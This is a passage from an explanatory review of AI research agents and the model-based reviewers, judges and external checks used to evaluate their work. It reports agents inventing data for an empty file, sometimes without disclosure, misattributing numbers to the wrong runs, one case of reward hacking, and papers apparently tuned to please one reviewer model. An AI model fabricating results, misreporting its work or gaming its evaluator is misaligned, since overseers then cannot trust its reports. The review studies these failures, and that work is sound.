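The reviewer did no better than chance when given only the paper. Adding the logs and code helped most with data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0%. False alarms would still be a problem in practice. If 100 of 1,000 papers had a fault, the reviewer would find about 78 of them but would also flag 270 sound papers.

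How a system records its work also affects how accurately auditors can check its claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) compared audits of 50 claims from each of three research agents and found that auditors were more accurate with DiscoveryAgent's records than with those of the other two. Each agent's claims were different, so some of the gap in accuracy may come from how hard the claims were to check.

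Logs can also give false reassurance. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine research agents and found that most unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. These values appear in the agents' files, so a check that only searches for the number misses almost all of these errors. A reviewer has to trace each number to the experiment it is supposed to describe. For *FARS* (2026), people similarly compared papers from an automated research system with its code, logs and raw outputs. In 37 of 282 reviews, they found contradictory numbers within a paper. They also found unfair comparisons and papers that left out unfavourable runs.

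### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated all four of Luo and colleagues' tests on newer systems. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) came closest, running seven models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, in a simple agent framework on 33 tasks that no agent could complete honestly. The correct response was always to report the problem and stop.

Three types of task matched pitfalls from the earlier study, with 21 runs of each. One run failed by choosing an unsuitable benchmark, and none failed by looking at test data or reporting only favourable metrics. These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. If the true failure rate were 13%, 21 runs would still produce no failures about one time in 20. Yang and colleagues did not test an evaluator that chooses among many experiments, the setting in which Luo and colleagues found the strongest bias.

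When the data file was empty, all seven models invented data and wrote a report, though some disclosed it. Taking the pressure to finish the task out of the prompt cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often.

### A closed and an open task in cosmology

In *Beyond AI as Assistants*, Xu and Borrett (2026) describe two systems from one project, one for tasks with a score and one for tasks without. The first, CMBEvolve, searches a tree of programs much as AlphaEvolve searches its archive. They applied it to simulated maps of how matter in the universe bends light, where the task was to detect maps that differ from the training data. The score came from a public competition and rose during the search.

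The second system, CosmoEvolve, imitates a research group. One agent acts as the head of the laboratory, holding meetings and assigning tasks to "student" agents. Xu and Borrett gave the system public data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope but no scientific objective. It compared temperature maps of the sky at different frequencies and found that their agreement depended on the frequencies and the level of detail. One of the papers it wrote recommended scale cuts, which limit the level of detail an analysis uses.

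Astronomers measure this detail by multipole, a number that is higher for finer detail. Xu and Borrett's plot of the system's results marks reference cuts at multipoles of 1,200 and 1,500, while the telescope team's official analysis supports using data up to about 5,000. The official analysis included many tests and corrections that the system's simpler study lacked. Xu and Borrett now warn that the results are not recommendations for ACT data, and thank members of the ACT team for pointing out an "unfortunate framing" in the first version of their preprint.

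The system may have calculated the disagreement between maps correctly, but it wrongly treated that disagreement as enough to justify a recommendation, and it took experts on the telescope to recognise the mistake. In the closed task, the competition's organisers had already decided what counted as success. Xu and Borrett present both results as preliminary, and the tasks differ in more than whether they had a score, so this is an illustration, not a controlled comparison.

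### An open-ended problem with a fixed metric

A task can also have a fixed metric but leave the method open. Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi (2026), in *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems*, had agents build a search tool for reports of faults in telephone networks. Given one report, the tool had to find another document about the same problem. People chose the metric, Recall@1, which here is the share of queries whose first result is correct. The agents could change how the tool represented documents, what examples it learned from and how it was built.

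| Search tool | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-built single model | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Human-built combination of models | 0.251 | 0.461 |
| Best tool from the agents | 0.343 | 0.630 |
| Best human-built system | 0.380 | 0.783 |

The agents' best tool reached 90% of the best human-built system's Recall@1, but only 80% of its Recall@10, which counts correct documents among the first ten results. The tool was the best of 238 experiments in eight campaigns, so its score may be slightly inflated. With 7,600 test queries, the standard error is about 0.005, and picking the best of 238 equally good tools would add at most about 0.015 to the score. That inflation is too small to explain the tool's lead over the other two human-built tools.

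The agents explored few of the many approaches the task allowed. Left alone, they adjusted standard settings such as the length of training. When the researchers listed other options in the code, the agents mostly switched between those instead of writing new methods. In some campaigns, the instructions described the main techniques behind the best human system, including combining several models and re-ranking the results, but no agent tried any of them. Running more experiments did not help either. The longest campaign ran 132 experiments and reached 0.265, while the best result came from a campaign of 17.

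The agents also repeated experiments and stopped early despite instructions to continue, so people had to supervise them. The project took 10 weeks, compared with about 10 months for the human-built systems, but the agents started with data, code and baselines that people had prepared. Min and colleagues recommend that people define the search space and direct the work while agents search within it.

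## Models that judge the finished research

The telephone-fault project could rank its agents' search tools because people had supplied a metric. No such metric exists for a finished paper, so The AI Scientist ends by using a model, called the Automated Reviewer, to evaluate the paper. The developers also used the reviewer's scores to measure whether the system was improving.

### How the Automated Reviewer decides

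Lu and colleagues built the Automated Reviewer on OpenAI's o4-mini. It takes a paper as a PDF file and works as follows.

1. The prompt tells the model to act as a researcher reviewing a submission to a prestigious venue. It includes the guidelines that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gives its reviewers.
2. The model writes five independent reviews. Each lists strengths and weaknesses, scores the paper for soundness, presentation and contribution, gives an overall score from 1 to 10, and recommends acceptance or rejection.
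3. A model then plays the area chair, the person who oversees a paper's reviews at a conference. It reads all five reviews, looks for a consensus and makes the final decision.

Using five reviews reduces the effect of chance differences between them, but not of a bias that all five share.

Lu and colleagues compared the decisions with those of ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes both its acceptances and rejections. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which might have been in o4-mini's training data, and a separate set from 2025, which could not have been. The human figures come from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, in which two committees independently judged about 10% of the submissions.

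| Measure | Human committees, NeurIPS | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Rejected papers wrongly accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers wrongly rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

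A decision counts as wrong here if it differs from the conference's or, for the human figures, from the other committee's. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. These shares are 83% and 48% for the Automated Reviewer on the 2025 papers, and 48% and 83% for the human committees. The averages are equal, but the committees mostly err by rejecting good papers and the Automated Reviewer by accepting bad ones.

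Sakana AI concludes that the Automated Reviewer is "as reliable as human reviewers" and points out that its F1 score is higher. This score combines the share of good papers that a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are good. It tends to be higher when a sample contains more good papers. ICLR accepted 44% of the 2025 sample, so a reviewer that accepted every paper would have scored 0.61, well above the human score of 0.49. The NeurIPS committees' error rates imply that they accepted only about a quarter of their papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two conferences is inexact, but no single conference has data for both halves of the comparison.

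The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper ranks above a randomly chosen rejected one. It is 0.65 for both the committees and the Automated Reviewer on 2025 papers, so the reviewer may separate good papers from bad about as well as people do but use a lower threshold for acceptance. By the rates in the table, it would accept about 66% of the 2025 sample. A stricter threshold would accept fewer bad papers but reject more good ones.

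### When few of the papers are good

The cost of a low bar depends on how many papers deserve to pass. Let p be the share of good papers in a batch, a the share of good papers that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of bad papers that it accepts. The share of good papers among those it accepts is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a system writes 100 papers and 5 are good. At its 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 4.2 of the good papers and 49.4 of the 95 bad ones, so about 8% of the papers it accepted would be good. At human reviewers' error rates, about 2.4 good papers and 16.2 bad ones would be accepted, so about 13% would be good. The next table repeats the calculation for other batches.

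| Good papers in a batch of 100 | Good share of acceptances, Automated Reviewer | Good share of acceptances, human rates |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 56% | 69% |
| 5 | 8% | 13% |
| 1 | 2% | 3% |

The human committees would reject more than half of the good papers, while the Automated Reviewer would reject about one in six. It may therefore be more useful as a first filter than for the final decision. If people then reviewed the roughly 54 papers it accepted, and their errors were independent of its own, about 19% of the papers that passed both reviews would be good.

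These calculations assume that error rates measured on human papers also apply to generated ones, which nobody has shown. A generated paper may have faults that are easy to spot, such as the duplicated figures that Lu and colleagues list among the system's common failures, or faults that don't appear in the text at all. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a model that read only the papers did no better than chance at detecting data leakage or selective reporting.

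Model reviewers often seem lenient. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) compared reviews written entirely by a model with human reviews of the same conference papers. The model gave higher ratings, and the gap was largest for the weakest papers. It would have accepted some of those papers when people would have rejected them.

### Measuring progress with the system's own reviewer

Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025 and scored its papers with the Automated Reviewer. Papers from newer models scored higher, and the fitted trend accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments, although this gave it more chances of a lucky result. Sakana AI calls the trend across models "a clear scaling law". *The AI Scientist* (2026), a blog post from the Vector Institute, where co-author Jeff Clune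 is a faculty member, describes the present system as "a floor, not a ceiling".

The scores could track real progress even though the reviewer often misjudges individual papers. Lu and colleagues average over several papers, so random errors tend to cancel out, and those that remain are more likely to hide a trend than create one. A consistent preference is a bigger problem because newer models write more fluently and draw clearer figures. If the reviewer rewards this, scores will rise even when the research is no better.

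The test on conference papers can't rule this out. Human authors who write carefully may also tend to experiment carefully, so a reviewer could predict acceptance partly from the writing. A language model can write a polished account of a poor experiment, which would weaken that link.

It's still plausible that better models do better research, if only because they make fewer programming errors. Lu and colleagues could test this by asking people to rate papers from older and newer models without knowing which model wrote each one. Their human evaluation covered three papers from the template-free system, too few to test for a trend.

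### The workshop test

Those three papers, which people had selected but not edited, went to the ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. According to Sakana AI, it scored higher than 55% of the human-written papers. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had planned for any accepted paper. The other two papers fell below the threshold.

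This result is stronger evidence than a score from the Automated Reviewer because the workshop's reviewers had no connection to the system. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The successful paper also reported a negative result, and this workshop was more interested in negative results than most venues are. The researchers reviewed the three papers themselves and judged that one met the workshop's standard but none met the main conference's.

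One success in three papers is also too little data to estimate the system's success rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%, and it applies only to papers that people have already selected.

### A tournament of hypotheses

A judge can also compare two pieces of work instead of scoring each one. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that compares hypotheses in pairs before anyone tests them. A scientist states a research goal, and agents based on Gemini 2.0 propose and rank hypotheses.

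1. A model turns the goal into a research plan with criteria for a good hypothesis, such as novelty and feasibility. The scientist can change the criteria.
2. One agent writes hypotheses, and another reviews them with the help of web searches.
3. A ranking agent takes two hypotheses, simulates a scientific debate about their merits and picks a winner.
4. The system updates the Elo ratings of both hypotheses. Elo is a rating method that comes from chess.
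5. Other agents refine the top hypotheses and look for patterns in the debates. The system feeds these patterns back to the agents for the next round.

Elo ratings give the chance that one player will beat another. As *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) explains, a player with rating E₁ should beat a player with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

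A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76% of the time. The usual chess method changes the ratings more after a surprising result. If a rating can change by at most 32 points, the favourite gains about 8 points for winning this match but loses about 24 for losing it.

In the tournament, Elo ratings predict which hypothesis the ranking agent will prefer. If the agent always preferred the longer hypothesis, the ratings would predict its choices very well, and the longest hypothesis would rank first whether or not it was true.

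The order of two answers can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges from four model families the same pairs of answers in both orders, and the verdict changed in 55.4% of cases. Gottweis and colleagues report that the simulated debate reduced this kind of bias in their ranking agent.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose as the system spent more time on each goal. Gottweis and colleagues state that these ratings are "not based on independent ground truth". The agents writing new hypotheses had feedback from earlier debates, so the ratings may have risen because the ideas improved or because the agents' output shifted toward what the ranking agent rates highly.

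Several kinds of evidence suggest that the ratings are still informative. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated responses were more accurate on average. This supports using the ratings for questions with known answers, but choosing between untested hypotheses may be a different skill.

Experts also ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research goals that the experts had written. Co-Scientist came out best, with an average rank of 2.36 (1 is best). Random ranking would give each system an average of about 2.5, so the lead is small. The experts rated Co-Scientist's novelty at 3.64 out of 5 and its impact at 3.09. Gottweis and colleagues reported that the experts' preferences appeared to agree with the Elo ratings, but this comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't show whether the highest-rated hypothesis for a given goal is the best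 one.

Laboratory experiments test individual hypotheses more directly. Oncologists chose five drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. Experts chose three drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this disease, and one of them inhibited the cells. These results show that some highly rated ideas work, but not that the ratings predicted success, since experts made the final selection and nobody tested a comparable group of low-ranked drugs.

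In a microbiology test, the top-ranked hypothesis matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published. The group had given the system little background information. The ratings put a correct answer first, but this is a single case, and the researchers had chosen a question they knew had an answer.

### Papers revised until a model approves them

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also uses a judge to improve its papers. The system starts from a published machine-learning paper and its code, tries to find a better method and writes a new paper about it. A model-based reviewer called ScholarPeer then scores the draft from 1 to 10. If the score is below 8, other agents run further experiments to answer the criticisms and revise the paper, for up to two rounds. Finally, a meta-review agent either approves the paper or sends the method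 back for more work.

Judges can catch faults that a numerical score would miss. On a medical time-series problem, one of ScientistTwo's methods beat the original on five of six metrics. A critic agent rejected it because the gain came mainly from general training changes, such as label smoothing, rather than from the new mechanism the paper would have been about.

ScientistTwo produced papers for 86 of 107 problems, at an average cost of $3,765 each. Nam and colleagues compared them with the human-written papers the problems came from. Besides ScholarPeer, they used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, another model-based reviewer, which had played no part in developing ScientistTwo.

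| Papers | Number | ScholarPeer score | Stanford score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, NeurIPS 2025 | 38 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| ScientistTwo, NeurIPS problems | 33 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Human, ICLR 2026 | 5 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| ScientistTwo, ICLR problems | 4 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Human, ICML 2026 spotlights | 64 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| ScientistTwo, ICML problems | 49 | 7.6 | 5.7 |

ScholarPeer rated ScientistTwo's papers above the human papers in all three groups, but the Stanford reviewer gave higher scores to the human spotlight papers, which are those a conference picks out for special attention. The Stanford reviewer's average score for all 107 human papers is about 5.8, slightly above ScientistTwo's 5.7. Whether ScientistTwo outscores human authors therefore depends on the reviewer and the papers used. The comparison also favours ScientistTwo by leaving out the 21 problems on which it failed to produce a paper.

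For the 49 papers on ICML problems, the scores after each round of revision show how much of the improvement carried over to a reviewer outside the loop.

| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer score | Stanford score | Papers the Stanford reviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 24 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 36 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 34 |

The first round seems to have fixed problems that both reviewers penalize, since the Stanford reviewer accepted 12 more papers. In the second round, ScholarPeer's score rose by another 0.7 points, while the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer papers. That drop could be due to chance, but the Stanford reviewer's decisions give no sign that the second round improved the papers. One would expect this result if the system had started to adapt to ScholarPeer in particular.

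Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced human reviewers assess the 33 papers on NeurIPS problems. On a scale where 3 means equal quality and higher numbers favour ScientistTwo, their overall average was 3.0. They preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) but rated the human methods slightly higher for soundness (2.9). For the same problems, ScholarPeer had put ScientistTwo 1.1 points ahead, and the Stanford reviewer had put it 0.1 points ahead. The scales differ, but the Stanford reviewer, which was outside the loop, came closer to the human result.

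Matching papers from a leading conference would be a large advance on The AI Scientist's three workshop papers. However, ScientistTwo started with a published problem, a working method and its code, while The AI Scientist started with a broad theme. The human evaluation was also small and separate from any conference's review, and Nam and colleagues report no margins of error for its ratings.

The system also checks whether each paper matches its code, which a reviewer who sees only the paper cannot do. Without the agents that make corrections, 11 of 50 papers described a method that differed from the code, and one project contained reward hacking. After the corrections, all 49 remaining papers passed. The agents looked for much the same faults as the final audit, so the result shows that they can fix those faults, but not that the papers have no others.

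### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also prefer work from a model like itself. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. The Automated Reviewer could have a similar bias, since OpenAI made o4-mini, the model that proposes ideas in the template-free system, and the o1 model that can write its papers. Tests on human papers would not reveal this bias.

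Measuring the bias is difficult because a model that prefers its own answers may be right that they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. They used two models from each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), and no judge evaluated its own answers. They scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Family that wrote the answers | Average score from its own family's judge | Average score from the other three judges |
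|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |

All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The Yi judge scored Yi's answers about as highly as the other families' answers, but the other judges scored Yi's answers lowest, so the Yi judge overrated them by comparison. Controlling for answer length, style and the preferences of human reviewers did not remove the effect.

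Familiarity may explain much of the family effect. Words and word fragments in same-family answers were, on average, about twice as predictable to the judge as those in answers from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this correlation does not establish the cause.

If judges respond to familiar text, removing the author's name should make little difference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested this with answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding which model had written the answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Even Qwen, which put its own answer first in fewer than 1% of its judgments, ranked that answer higher than the other judges did.

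*Play Favorites* (2025) found that self-preference varies by model. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed it, weaker Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B showed the opposite tendency. The paper found no family preference among Llama or Mistral models. The bias was small, but it was about as large as the difference between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

### Does a reviewer from another family solve the problem?

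The obvious remedy is to use a reviewer from a different family, as Fujimura did. Results from Awuni and colleagues suggest this would remove an advantage of several percentage points when two answers are compared. A panel of judges from several families could also keep any one family from dominating. Awuni and colleagues found that changing a panel's make-up from an equal mix of all four families altered 18.5% of its decisions.

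Using a reviewer from a different model family doesn't help with preferences that all the families share. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers preferred papers written by models, even when the researchers changed the reviewing model. The researchers then picked 15 pairs of human and model papers on the same topics with the largest gaps in the model reviewers' scores, and asked people to compare them. People judged the human paper better in 56.7% of cases and the model's paper better in 33.3%. This was a small sample of extreme cases, so it doesn't show how often people and model reviewers disagree on ordinary papers.

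*LLM-REVal* also looked at human-written papers that model reviewers had repeatedly scored low. Human reviewers at ICLR had given them scores of around 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one. A shared preference among model reviewers could therefore cause a system to discard good work as well as keep bad work.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* found no such preference. Its model reviewer inflated the ratings of both papers written by people alone and papers written with a model's help, without favoring either group. The two findings may be compatible, because a person who writes a paper with a model's help still decides much of its content, while the papers in *LLM-REVal* came from models.

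Gottweis and colleagues asked two OpenAI models and two Gemini models to rank Co-Scientist's outputs against those of other systems, and all four put Co-Scientist first. The agreement makes it less likely that the Gemini models ranked it first only because it was built on Gemini. It doesn't rule out a bias that OpenAI and Gemini models share, such as one toward longer or more detailed hypotheses.

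## Checks that the system does not control

Even reviewers from different model families can share a bias, so when models both write the objectives and judge the results, only an external check can show whether the results hold up. This check can be a laboratory experiment, a proof checker, or a measure or judgment that people control. For example, SAGA's models can write a new scorer for a drug, but they cannot decide how the drug behaves in an assay. The system may still choose what to submit to the check and how to interpret the outcome, and either choice can introduce errors.

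### A yeast laboratory that tests its own hypotheses

Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues connected a hypothesis generator to a robotic laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden (*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, 2026). The laboratory studies baker's yeast and continues a line of "robot scientists" led by Ross King. The first of these, Adam, used robots to test competing hypotheses about yeast genes long before language models (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

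1. The researchers assembled about 60,000 facts about yeast, such as which gene deletions make cells sensitive to a chemical.
2. A program searched these facts for logical patterns and found 735 rules.
3. A regression linked the rules to measured levels of amino acids in yeast strains that each lack one gene. This produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses. For example, cells that tolerate lithium poorly tend to contain little arginine, so extra arginine might protect them.
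4. Language models designed experiments for selected hypotheses and turned them into instructions for the machines.
5. Robots grew yeast with and without the supplement and the source of stress. Instruments recorded growth and measured what had accumulated inside the cells.

The language models therefore designed the tests but did not generate the hypotheses. Each test also had a negative control, a different amino acid that should not produce the same effect. The table shows the nine hypotheses the researchers evaluated. For the last hypothesis, they reused data from an earlier control.

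| Supplement | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Observed resistance | Specific to the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher | No |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower | No |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change | No |
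| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change | No |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change | No |

Three of the system's predictions were right about the direction of the effect, three were wrong, and three tests showed no clear change. Guessing would also get half of the six clear effects right on average. The sample is too small to judge the hypothesis generator, but the experiments were necessary because nothing in the earlier data could be used to tell which predictions would fail.

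The controls matter as much as the main measurements. Glutamate improved growth under formic acid by 9.5% per millimolar (a unit of concentration), but alanine, the negative control, improved it by 486% at 10 millimolar, so the protection was not specific to glutamate. The system chose its own controls, and if it had chosen a less revealing one, the same accurate measurements of glutamate could have supported the misleading claim that the protection was specific.

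A predicted effect can also occur for a reason other than the one in the hypothesis. Glutamate made cells more sensitive to spermine, as predicted, but did not build up inside them, so Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that a substance the cells make from glutamate was responsible. Only the caffeine experiment matched the prediction for both accumulation and resistance.

The aminoadipate hypothesis came from the system's own results. A regression on the formic acid data ranked the substances that best predicted resistance, and the system picked the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate improved growth under formic acid by 7% per millimolar. However, aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast. If either one alone stops most growth, adding the other can't reduce it much further, and this may look like protection. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge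 that such saturation could have affected the result.

People set the limits of the research by deciding which facts to include, restricting the database to things the laboratory could act on, and reviewing the proposed experiments for safety. They also prepared solutions and occasionally moved sample plates between machines. Within those limits, the system ranked hypotheses by the strength of a statistical association, which is a poor guide to whether an answer would matter to biology. In Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, King says that people remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results.

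*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes the Virtual Lab, in which language-model agents designed nanobodies, a small type of antibody. A person set the agenda and ran the laboratory tests, in which some of the nanobodies bound their targets. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that A-Lab made inorganic compounds automatically, but that later scrutiny raised doubts about how it had identified them. Although a system cannot alter the material in front of an instrument, it can still misread the instrument's data.

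### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematics has a stricter check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a person or model writes a statement and its proof in code. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results under fixed rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how persuasive it sounds.

The checker verifies only the statement in the code, which may differ from the one people had in mind. An invented example uses twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody had proved by 2025 that there are infinitely many. To say so formally, one can state that for every number n there is a number p such that p is greater than n *and* both p and p + 2 are prime. Suppose a model writes "if … then" (the arrow) where it needed "and":

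```lean
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, p > n → (Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The theorem in the code is now that for every n there is some p such that, *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. The proof chooses p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than n, the condition is false, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true. The proof is therefore correct and Lean accepts it, but it contains no information about twin primes.

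Someone who knows the problem could spot this error in one line, but it is much harder to spot in a theorem that depends on hundreds of new definitions, any of which may be slightly wrong. A proof can also rest on an extra axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, but a person still has to decide whether they are acceptable and whether the definitions express the intended ideas.

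### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results the company judged significant. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

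The selection matters little for a proof that Lean has checked, because a valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed. It matters much more for proofs that have not been checked this way. As an invented example, suppose a model correctly solves 400 of 4,000 problems, and 5% of its 3,600 failures produce a wrong proof that looks right. If a company published everything that looked right, 180 of the 580 proofs, or 31%, would be wrong. When most attempts fail, even a low rate of convincing errors can make a large share of the published proofs wrong.

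Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says an internal audit found the wrong sign, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts.

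The second Infobae article, from late November, still gives the formalised share as about 42%. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. Nobody appears to have completed an independent review of the whole collection.

Even where a Lean version exists, it may not match the manuscript. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have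 found two different proofs. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it does not verify the written proof.

Lean also can't determine whether a result is new or valuable. Infobae reported in October that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Only one of the 30 had a Lean proof. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of the statements as well as the proofs, and OpenAI then decided which ones were significant.

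Outsiders can't check a result without access to it. OpenAI said in late October that it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

### Unpublished questions, graded by the people who had studied them

No checker can verify that a machine-learning paper addresses a good question and tests it properly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, and had the original authors grade the agents' papers. One submission concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other concerned how to detect when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. The graders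 knew the subject far better than typical conference reviewers, including those who read The AI Scientist's workshop papers.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional computing for experiments. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They solved every engineering problem they met except one software bug, which people had to patch. The authors rejected both papers.

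| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both authors found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave them up too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

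The agents also received reviews from models, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. A separate model instance that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better study. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviews may not have distinguished good papers from bad ones, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

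The agents reported their failures, replacing attractive claims with negative results when the evidence contradicted those claims. The researchers found no significant reward hacking. The authors' judgment was still useful here because an honest report can fail to answer the question.

This judgment has weaknesses. The reviewers had co-authored the evaluation, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Several members of the core team had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit. The team disclosed this and released the reviews, along with the logs for the question that had since become public. They also repeated the experiment on tables using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw similar failures. Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the results don't cover stronger models that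 the researchers could not test.

### Ten alignment failures with fixed measures

The same model did much better when people had decided in advance how to measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten undesirable behaviours in other language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

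The researchers chose all ten targets. They assembled three to five benchmarks for each, mostly from published work by others, and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting a benchmark. For each target, they also set aside another benchmark that the agents never saw. The agents chose the training methods and wrote the code, but they could not change the scores.

For each benchmark b, the system calculates the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

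closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The objective is the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Suppose method A closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, while method B closes 20% on all three. A has the higher ordinary average, 40% against 20%, but its geometric mean is zero, while B's is 20%. An agent therefore can't score well by improving only the easiest measures.

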